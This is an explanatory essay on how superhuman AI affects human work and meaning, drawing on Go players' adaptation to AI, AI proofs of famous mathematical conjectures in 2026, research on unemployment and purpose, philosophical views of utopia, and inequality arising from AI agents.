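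Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program stronger than any human, to judge the first 60 moves of each game. A move scored 100 if it was as good as KataGo's own choice, and lost a point for each percentage point by which it lowered the chance of winning. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player scored 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

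To measure novelty, the researchers looked for the first move in each game that led to a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves tend to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 they came earlier. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, they scored 0.61 points below other moves before AI and only 0.09 below afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI led players to explore new moves, and that this may have improved their play. But each game has only one such move, and the other moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, so most of the total gain must have come from the other moves.

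*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analyses 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional players from 2015 to 2019. Before the release of the Go program Leela, the average move left a player 2.47 percentage points less likely to win than the AI's choice would have. After the release, that gap shrank by about 30%. Players made fewer big errors, and their worst mistake in a game reduced their chance of winning by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before. Young players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues think the young were more open to the programs and better at using them.

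Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had not simply memorised the AI's moves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, where they could hardly have memorised the best replies, because 99% of games have left every sequence on record by move 21. They even got better at answering opponents' moves that the AI would not have chosen. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves by AI to the record, as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had merely been copying new ideas from AI, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

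These tests rule out rote copying of whole games better than they rule out memory of smaller patterns, because a player can memorise a good sequence for one corner and use it on a board that is otherwise new. Still, the players had learned something that worked in positions they had never studied, without an AI to consult.

In many of the chatbot experiments, by contrast, people did worse on their own after using AI. The rules of Go probably explain much of the difference. Professionals can train with AI but must play tournaments without it, so it helps them only through what they remember or understand. Choi and colleagues call this the instructional role of AI, as opposed to its role as an assistant. Lawyers can use AI while they work on a case, so they have less reason to learn from it.

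### Lee Sedol's retirement

Just after the 2016 match, Lee said AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. When he retired three years later, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the top player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in a 2024 interview with The New York Times, he again blamed his defeat for his retirement. He said he could no longer enjoy the game, and that people had lost much of their awe for creativity and originality since AI arrived.

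Individual style may have suffered too. Professionals now often invade a corner in the first few moves, which teachers used to discourage, because AI programs rate it highly. Fans of Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, call him "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like an AI. The novelty scores don't show whether players have become more alike. Two games that follow the same AI plan but differ at move 9 can both count as novel, so professionals could depart from past play while becoming more similar to one another. Shin and colleagues, who calculated the scores, leave the question of style to later research.

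Most professional Go players continued their careers. Large companies in East Asia still sponsored tournaments, and Choi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the winner of Japan's Kisei tournament received about $413,000.

Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone could now beat any of his successors. The website Chess.com still passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of them rarely play, and the pandemic and a popular television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, brought in a lot of newcomers, but the superiority of machines did not put them off. Computers have also made cheating easy, so organisers now have to check whether players are secretly using them.

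### How AI overtook mathematicians

In mathematics, the change took months. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

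On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of them and to have solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them, but each success cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

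An OpenAI model also proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed had been open since 1859 and was the most famous problem in mathematics.

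Experts did not expect the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved so soon. Claude had tried it in August and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from the approaches in that work to the full hypothesis. He may have been right about those approaches, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast was proved wrong three months later.

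The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but hardly anyone could learn from it. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that a version in ordinary mathematical language would run to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary, so someone may still find a much shorter version that mathematicians can understand.

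### The Leiden Declaration and Tao's proposal

Mathematicians had begun to organise before most of these results. About 60 researchers met in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which appeared on 2 June. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for what they publish, and credit the human work their results depend on. It also suggests that protecting the field's values may justify delaying results. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

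Gizmodo reported just over 130 signatories at the launch, and the declaration's website later listed 4,445, including some from other fields such as medicine. That many signatures show wide concern, but signing takes only a minute, so they do not show close agreement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, broadly supports the declaration but has not signed it. The working group based the text on AI as it was in May 2026. The declaration mainly covers credit, correctness and control by companies, with much less on what mathematicians would do if AI surpassed them at everything.

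Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, addressed that question in July in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay based on the lecture, argues that mathematicians have several goals, such as solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. These goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which others then studied and taught, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a sign of progress on the other goals. AI weakens this link because it can solve a problem without anyone learning anything.

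Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects AI to speed up the early stages most, causing unread proofs to pile up. He proposes giving less prestige to whoever proves a result first and more to those who explain and digest it. As a rule of thumb, he thinks nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

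Tao also warns that AI could explain proofs too smoothly. An awkward passage in a human paper often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. As a young man, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers maddening, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them.

Tao assumes only that AI becomes reasonably good at research. A superintelligence might also explain proofs, including their awkward passages, better than any mathematician. Tao would answer that people still have to absorb a result themselves. That seems right, but absorbing results that an AI has found and explained is more like studying than doing research, and universities may not pay many people to study.

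### Finding an answer and understanding it

Many mathematicians say understanding was always the goal of their work. They often cite William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by producing more theorems. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a discussion recorded at the Congress, Akshay Venkatesh compares research to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Fellow panellist Ravi Vakil says that mathematicians have always valued this and that AI is only forcing them to admit it.

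The host Steven Strogatz then asked whether mathematics would still be fun if AI could prove theorems, ask questions and explain ideas much better than people. Venkatesh replied that when he started graduate school, he met students far better than himself and realised he would never be the best, but was happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. This helps explain why Lee suffered more than most Go professionals. He had been the best, or close to it, while a player ranked 300th had always known others were stronger. The comparison is limited, though, because Venkatesh's classmates left him plenty of problems to solve, and an AI that could solve any problem on request might not.

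In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, an essay from late July, the early-career mathematician Hampshire describes "a profound spiritual crisis" over this loss. Hampshire sees discovering new mathematics as one of the ways people have reached the sacred, and even learning an old theorem as a conversation with the person who first found it. Colleagues try to console Hampshire by saying that people could still judge, teach and enjoy the AI's proofs. Hampshire compares this to telling a novelist never to write again but to carry on reviewing.

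Two mathematicians have drawn opposite conclusions from the same thought experiment, Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Hampshire asks why anyone should have to write in a world where every masterpiece arrives before its author can finish it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He thinks a mathematician there would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once. A better AI could help Litt understand more answers, as he wants, but it would also leave fewer problems for people to solve themselves, which is what Hampshire cares about.

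Some mathematicians have mixed feelings. Gowers twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. According to The Decoder, he found it unpleasant "to have the rug pulled out from under my feet", but was glad to see the problems solved. Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's October proofs, on very different problems, used a favourite trick of his and two papers that built on it. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative.

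Like the protests over GPT-4o, these accounts show how strongly some people feel, but not how common each reaction is. Sauer's account comes from *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the website Proofs and Prompts of responses that mathematicians chose to send in within days of the October release. Lee's retirement drew more news coverage than another professional's decision to keep playing. The Association for Human Mathematics objected after the release that mathematicians had not asked for this work, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the group speaks only for its members. Confident predictions of the end of human mathematics need the same caution, because people who work for AI start-ups are heavily over-represented among those making them, according to *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students.

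The reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the Congress and was surprised that many felt optimistic about their own work. Some used AI to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the subject or to fill gaps in proofs. But these interviews took place in July, before the results of October and November, and opinions have changed fast. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that in an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said it surpassed him on some tasks.

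### Why researchers have more to lose than players

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, explains why Go is a poor guide to mathematics. Go is a contest between people, so they can go on competing however strong the machines become. Mathematics accumulates, and a theorem that someone has proved stays proved. An AI that wins a game in Seoul does not spoil a match in Tokyo, but an AI that proves a theorem in San Francisco ends the race to prove it everywhere. Mathematicians could agree to keep AI away from certain problems, as tournaments keep it away from the board. A single outsider with a few hundred dollars could then break the agreement for everyone.

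Being first matters because many rewards depend on it. In early December, the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to pay $1 million for the Riemann proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The Navier-Stokes result led to a quarrel over credit. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge had been using on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

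Although young players gained most from AI in Go, young mathematicians may lose most from it, because they need new results to get a permanent post, which professors already have. Supervisors also train graduate students on problems that are new but not too hard, and AI can now solve many of these. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious.

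One very strong mathematician has led others to leave a field before. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he was less successful at conveying the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left and the field died, although nobody had stopped them from working on it. Clearer explanations might have kept them there, so an AI that explained its proofs well would do less damage than one that produced millions of lines of code, though it would not restore the reward for proving a result first.

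The usual reply is that mathematicians will move to whatever AI cannot do. Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal at the Congress, expects people to supply new theories while AI handles technical details, and to keep redefining what counts as a detail. Mathematicians have adapted successfully in this way for decades as computers took over calculations. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the same medal that day, thinks AI will very soon be better at everything professional mathematicians now do, and he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Deng's approach works only while people can still do something better than AI. Events over the next four months support Tsimerman's view on solving problems, but they do not settle whether AI will match people at building theories.

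### What the two cases suggest about other work

Go is an encouraging precedent for work that people value because a person does it, such as sport or live music. It is less encouraging for most workers, because people value their work mainly for its result, as a patient values a correct diagnosis. Contests also support few people, because spectators mostly want to watch the best. The study by Choi and colleagues covered five years of major professional games and included only 1,242 players.

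Mathematics is a better guide than Go to how AI could affect work that rewards being first, such as scientific discovery and invention. If mathematics is typical of such work, newcomers will feel the change before their seniors do, and it may come faster than experts expect.

Most jobs don't closely resemble either case. Accountants, for example, don't compete to be the first to finish a company's accounts, and the company will need new accounts next year even if an AI does this year's perfectly. Accountants would lose work because customers preferred a cheaper or better service. They could lose it gradually, client by client, which would give them more time to adjust than the mathematicians had.

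The lesson from Go that other professions could most easily apply is to test trainees without AI. Go players learned from AI because they knew they would have to perform without it, and unaided tests could create the same incentive. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University tells his students that having AI do their homework is like taking a forklift to the gym. He sees test scores splitting into two groups, with students who use AI to understand what confuses them scoring higher. But Go players also had tournaments ahead of them, while a medical student who expects to work beside a superintelligence might pass an unaided exam and never need the skill again.

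## Purpose and self-worth when human effort is no longer needed

A doctor who lost her job to a superintelligence would lose her salary, which a government could replace. Sick people would also stop needing her, and no payment could make up for that. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) warns that work and creation have long been central to people's identity and self-worth, so many could find life purposeless if AI took these over. The argument has four steps:

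1. People get much of their purpose and self-respect from being useful to others or from achieving difficult things.
2. A superintelligence would make their contributions unnecessary.
3. Nothing else would give them as much purpose and self-respect.
4. Many people would therefore lose both.

Being useful is different from achieving something. A woman who collects her neighbour's prescriptions every week is useful, but she would hardly call it an achievement. A man who swims the English Channel achieves something without being of use to anyone. A delivery robot would make the woman's trips unnecessary, but the swim is still worth doing even though ferries cross the Channel.

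### What people lose with their jobs

The classic evidence that people need more from work than pay comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes the village about two years later, when only one family in five still had a member in regular work. People had far more free time, which the researchers call a "tragic gift", but they did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although it had stopped charging for them. The researchers secretly counted how often people stopped as they walked down the main street, and found that about two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with a sixth of the women. One man filling in a record of his day wrote, for the hour from ten to eleven, only that midday came round in the meantime.

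Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but running a household still filled their days. This suggests that necessary work helps people even when it is unpaid, though it may not be enough. One woman said she had worked harder in the factory but liked that life better, partly because she wasn't stuck in one place.

The villagers were also very poor. Their income averaged a quarter of normal wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. The poorest families were the most likely to have fallen into despair or apathy. If AI made everyone rich, people would have the free time without the poverty, so Marienthal can't show how they would use it.

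Marie Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a sense of being useful to others, status, and a push to be active. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the research on this theory. Employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people did. Together with money, the five accounted for 19% of the variation in people's mental health. That is a sizeable share, but these are correlations, and depression may make people's days feel emptier whether or not they have a job.

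Studies that follow the same people for years deal with part of this problem. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) analyzed 15 years of surveys of more than 24,000 people in Germany and found that people became less satisfied with life when they lost their jobs. On average, their satisfaction did not fully recover even after they found new ones.

Some of this unhappiness comes from shame, because unemployed people live among others who work and expect them to work too. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found in the German surveys that unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but nobody now thought they should have one. People who retired straight from work showed no change in satisfaction on average. If AI did all the work, nobody would expect anyone to have a job, and much of this shame would presumably disappear.

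### Retirement and free money

Retirement shows what can happen when people stop working without disgrace and with a secure income. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites retired people as a good example of how people can build an identity outside paid work. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that Bostrom also gives the example of children, who few people think would be better off going back to work in mills.

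The comparison is less encouraging when researchers look at Jahoda's five benefits separately. *The need for work* (Paul and Batinic, 2009) surveyed 998 Germans and compared employees with students, homemakers and retired people. Those without jobs had no less status than employees, but less structure, contact, shared purpose and activity. In the later analysis by Paul and colleagues, retired people lacked the five benefits almost as much as the unemployed did. So ending the stigma of not working would restore people's status, but it would not replace the other four benefits.

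Retirement also comes at the end of a working life. Daniel, the invented cancer patient, is a retired nurse who can look back on forty years of helping people and feel he has earned his rest. An 18-year-old who had never been needed would have no such memories. Children are free from work too, but adults tell them they are preparing for a time when others will rely on them.

Trials that give people money come closer to testing what happens when they no longer have to earn it. In a study by the American organisation OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded. Most people kept their jobs and all of them knew the money would stop, so the study did not test life without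 work.

Reshma Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated work from money more directly. They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without work, and the third got neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than the money alone did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Few refugees in the camps had jobs, so shame at being out of work probably explains little of these results. But the refugees also had few other ways to spend their days, whereas people in a rich society could join an orchestra or learn to sail.

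All these people lived in societies that still ran on human work and respected those who did it. No study can show how people would feel if nobody worked, because their schools, friendships and ideas of a good person could have changed by then. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most people do better with some structure, company and a sense of being useful, and that many find these hard to arrange for themselves. Clubs could supply the structure and company, but whether people could still feel useful depends on how much AI leaves for them to do.

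### From redundant workers to redundant people

Being worse than an AI at everything would not by itself make people useless. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. People could be useful to a superintelligence in the same way if its time were scarce. But if an hour of its work cost 10 pence and achieved as much as ten hours of a person's, an hour of the person's work would be worth only a penny. That work would still help a little, but few people would base their self-respect on so small a contribution.

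If human effort were no longer needed, many people would have no paid work, but they could still bring up children, get fit or learn Italian. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly superficial problem. His remedy is a culture of leisure, in which schools prepare people to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs.

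Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) focuses on a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Tiny robots might exercise people's muscles while they slept, so nobody would have to run to stay healthy, and an AI could put Italian straight into someone's brain. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he compares practical needs to an insect's hard outer shell, which holds the soft parts together. People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and it isn't obvious what would give their lives structure if they no longer had to.

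AI might make even parents redundant. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom as suggesting that people might be "slightly harming" their children whenever they did "DIY parenting", because an AI could do it better. A few human efforts would keep their value, such as a child's drawing for her parents, which matters because she drew it.

The same exception may cover much of parenting. An AI could probably choose a better bedtime story and read it more expressively. But if a boy wants his father to read to him, the AI can't give him that. Bostrom's claim is more convincing for tasks where only the result counts, such as noticing that a rash is dangerous. A parent who left those tasks to the AI would still have plenty to do.

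The post-instrumental world also requires more than superintelligence, because somebody has to invent the muscle robots and the brain editing, show that they are safe, and persuade people to use them. A superintelligence might speed this up enormously, but people could still spend years or decades in a world where AI did most intellectual work and they had to exercise for themselves. For those years, Bostrom's advice about leisure is more useful than his thoughts on the post-instrumental world.

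### Achievement when the machine does the difficult part

AI could leave people with jobs that are no longer much of an achievement well before it makes anyone redundant. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They consider an achievement greater if the result is valuable, the person's own actions brought it about without much luck, it took effort or time, and the person chose to do it. Winning the lottery is valuable but isn't an achievement, because the result depends almost entirely on luck.

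Suppose Ana, a translator, used to spend three months on a novel. Now an AI produces the draft, and she reads it in a week and changes twenty words. The translation is just as good, but she deserves less credit because she contributed less and put in less effort. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers in this position to a musician's road crew, whose help is necessary but who don't perform.

They don't claim that harder is always better. Someone who finds an easier way to reach the same result may have achieved more, and making a translation needlessly difficult earns no extra praise. As remedies, they suggest that workers might take pride in what a team achieves, or add something personal to a machine's product, as a carver might decorate a factory-made chair.

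*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weaker is that automation makes some achievements disappear, and the stronger is that it leaves workers with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. With today's AI, only the weaker version seems safe. Ana could use the eleven weeks she saves to write a novel, which might be a greater achievement than translating one. A superintelligence makes the stronger version more plausible, because it could write the novel too. Ana might still be proud of her novel, but she could no longer believe that the world would have lacked a good book if she hadn't written it.

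Early research on people who work with AI gives some support to both sides. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,562 people. When people did one task with a chatbot and then a different one alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%. People who did both tasks alone changed little. This may be a brief contrast effect, in which working alone seems dull just after working with AI, and being bored for an hour is much less serious than losing one's purpose.

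In a 2025 study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some missed writing code themselves, because being good at it had been part of their identity. Others realized they cared more about what the code did and were glad to produce more of it. The participants were well paid, worked for a company that sells AI, and still had plenty of decisions to make. Their answers suggest that having AI write the code can feel like a loss or a gain depending on whether someone valued the work or its result. People who value results have more to fear from a superintelligence than this study could show, because it might one day produce the same results without any contribution from them.

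### Games as chosen obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts the rule that she must use a club because without it there would be no golf. Machines cannot make this kind of activity unnecessary, because it was never necessary in the first place, and a robot that dropped the ball in the hole for her would not help her play.

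Suits imagined a utopia in which machines met every need, and argued that its people would have nothing left to do but play games. By his definition, playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which includes much more than sport. A man who builds a table with hand tools when he could have a better one delivered the next day is playing a game in this sense. A mathematician who refuses to look at an AI's proof until she has found her own is also playing one.

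In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher defends a life devoted to games. He accepts that it hardly matters whether a golfer's ball goes into the hole, but argues that players can still develop real skill, take pride in craftsmanship and make friends, which are good whether or not anyone needs the result. Games also let people accomplish something real, while a drug could only make them feel that they had. Most professional Go players kept playing after AI surpassed them, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that people pay to watch others compete at video games that computers can easily win.

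The Economist also suggests looking at groups who already live without ordinary work, such as aristocrats, monks and athletes. They are imperfect models. Aristocrats had a rank above other people, which not everyone can have. Monks may do little that an economist would count as useful, but many believe they are serving God, which they would consider more important than any job. Athletes come closest to Suits's utopia, though successful ones also have fans.

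Some people would find a life of games empty, a worry Suits himself raised. Towards the end of his book, the Grasshopper fears that people in utopia would decide life was not worth living if they were only playing, and would persuade themselves that their carpentry and science were useful after all. The objection is much stronger for a nurse, whose pride depends on patients needing care, than for a climber, whose pride never depended on anyone needing her at the top of the mountain. The nurse could not get his pride back by nursing actors who pretended to be ill.

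Games might also become less interesting in a world with superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post on *Deep Utopia*, describes a hypothetical computer that could use each weightlifter's genes and ideal training to predict, years in advance, exactly how much they would lift. The contest would then hold little suspense. If people could also redesign their bodies, organisers would struggle to decide what counted as fair.

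Accurate forecasts of results would hurt professional sport more than amateur sport. Most people at a parkrun already know roughly where they will finish, and they come anyway. People with the self-control to train for a marathon could also agree not to ask for the forecast, just as readers avoid being told how a detective story ends.

Danger is harder to preserve. For some climbers, risking their lives is part of what makes climbing Everest serious. If a machine could rescue anyone within seconds, that risk would be gone. Bostrom briefly mentions areas without such protection, and Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when a climber there falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Saving her would show later climbers that the danger wasn't real, but leaving her to die to preserve other people's sense of achievement would be monstrous.

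### Things that only one person can do

Games can give people achievements, but they do less to satisfy the wish to be useful. Bostrom argues that people can still need things from one another that an AI can't provide. If a man cares what his friend wants, and she wants a wedding speech from him personally, he has a reason to write it himself. Traditions are similar, he told Clearer Thinking, because a family that sends robots to perform the ceremony has not kept up its tradition.

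People could even create such purposes deliberately. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will make someone happier. The reviewer rightly finds this gimmicky. The climber would know that her friend had invented the need to give her something to do, much like a parent who hides a child's shoes so that the child can help find them.

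Many needs of this kind arise without anyone inventing them, though. A man who has treated his sister badly owes her an apology, and an AI can't make it for him, even if it could write a better letter. He didn't choose this obligation to fill his time, and it matters to both of them whether he succeeds. If people's ties to one another survive, many purposes like this will too.

Purpose that comes from being wanted by particular people would be unequally spread. A woman with three children and a large church would have plenty of people who wanted something from her in particular. A man with no family, whose self-respect came from keeping the town's boilers running, might have none. His neighbours valued him for keeping their houses warm, and the houses would now stay warm without him. He would need new relationships as well as a new hobby. A society that wanted to protect people from losing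 their purpose would have to start with people like him.

People may also be able to live meaningfully without being useful at all. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's utopia could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. A woman in her last weeks, too weak to help anyone, may find great meaning in her garden and her grandchildren. But she probably made the garden and helped raise the grandchildren's parents, so her case does not show that appreciation would be enough for a whole life.

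Bostrom also hopes that people would notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which the sun hides by day. He thinks urgent needs hide them in the same way, and that people could see them once nobody was hungry or ill. Some retired people do seem to discover such values, while others mostly watch television. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh beauty and pleasure against lost meaning, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

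### Minor characters in their own story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that people could lose something important even if a superintelligence were kind and everyone were healthy, rich and free. His example was the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels that is run by vast artificial intelligences called Minds. Its human citizens live for about four hundred years and can have almost anything they want. Yudkowsky thinks the trouble is the Minds themselves, because they have replaced humans as the main characters.

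Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan could have led the armies without them and in the end defeats her himself. Some of the Culture's people try to find purpose by helping less fortunate societies. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this faster and better, so the people only have minor roles that someone has found for them.

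Yudkowsky expects that if people could have the same health, wealth and freedom with or without far greater minds acting in their world, most would choose to be without them. Some readers replied that they would happily live in the Culture, and nobody has shown which view is more common. People may not have this choice, because they might not get the same health and wealth without a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answers that it could stay in the background while people slowly became more intelligent and decided what future they wanted. He would also prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious, partly so that its makers don't decide for everyone else that humanity should give up its leading role.

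Most people throughout history have had little influence on major events, and this has not made their lives pointless. A farmer's wife in 1300 had no influence on kings or wars, but she decided when to wean the baby and which hen to kill, and her family would have suffered if she had decided badly. Yudkowsky worries about people losing this everyday importance as well as their influence on major events. If a superintelligence ran the world's economy but left household decisions to people, their position might be much like hers, apart from having better medicine.

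If AI left some work to people, they would make mistakes that it could have prevented. Few would accept this in cancer research, where patients would die so that human scientists could feel needed. Many might accept it in planning a festival or designing a park. Being in charge would mean more to people in serious matters, but their mistakes would also do more harm.

Politics might still need human effort, since on some questions people can't get a better answer by staying out of it. Astral Codex Ten suggests politics as a source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. For example, someone would have to decide whether rescuers may enter dangerous climbing areas. A superintelligence could predict how many climbers would die under each rule and how many would regret having gone, but it could not make the rule the climbers' own decision, which they might care about as much as the rule itself.

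## Inequality between those who use AI and those who do not

People could fall behind because they have no access to AI, use a weaker system, use it less skilfully, or refuse to use it. A farmer in Malawi may have no electricity to run an AI, and a power line would help. A student in Lyon may use a free chatbot while a classmate pays for a much better one, and a subsidy would help. Two shopkeepers may subscribe to the same system when only one of them knows what to ask it, and lessons would help the other. None of these measures would help a retired teacher in Ohio who has the laptop, money and skill to use AI but wants nothing to do with it. That teacher needs a society in which people can still manage without AI.

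### Agents that compete for their users

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by finding a flat, writing to the landlord and negotiating the rent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents, or from differences in the agents' quality or number.

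Access, or availability, means being able to get and use at least one agent. Quality covers how intelligent, fast and reliable an agent is, which databases and services it can reach, and how it tends to behave. A pushy agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly with customers. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. A tenant with one agent might enquire about ten flats in a day, while a letting company with a thousand could track every listing in the city and adjust its rents by the hour. Extra agents add less when they are alike, because their work overlaps.

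Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from earlier tools in two ways. People can hand them whole tasks, so running many agents is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents also compete with one another. If a tenant and a landlord negotiate through agents, the rent may depend less on how well the two people argue than on whose agent is better.

Wealthy people have long hired lawyers and brokers to compete for them, so the advantage of having an AI agent is only partly new. But a company can copy a good agent, unlike a good lawyer, a thousand times in an afternoon, which could widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. For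 example, an agent could dispute an unfair charge that its user would otherwise pay to avoid an hour on the phone.

They see websites as the obstacle, because many block agents and some have sued the companies that make them. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Without such a rule, a rental site could admit only landlords' agents, and a tenant's agent would be of little use there, however good it was.

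### Countries with little access

Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. In early 2026, 27.5% of people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes the gap as widening, and it grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points in a few months. But the number of users grew at fairly similar rates, about 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

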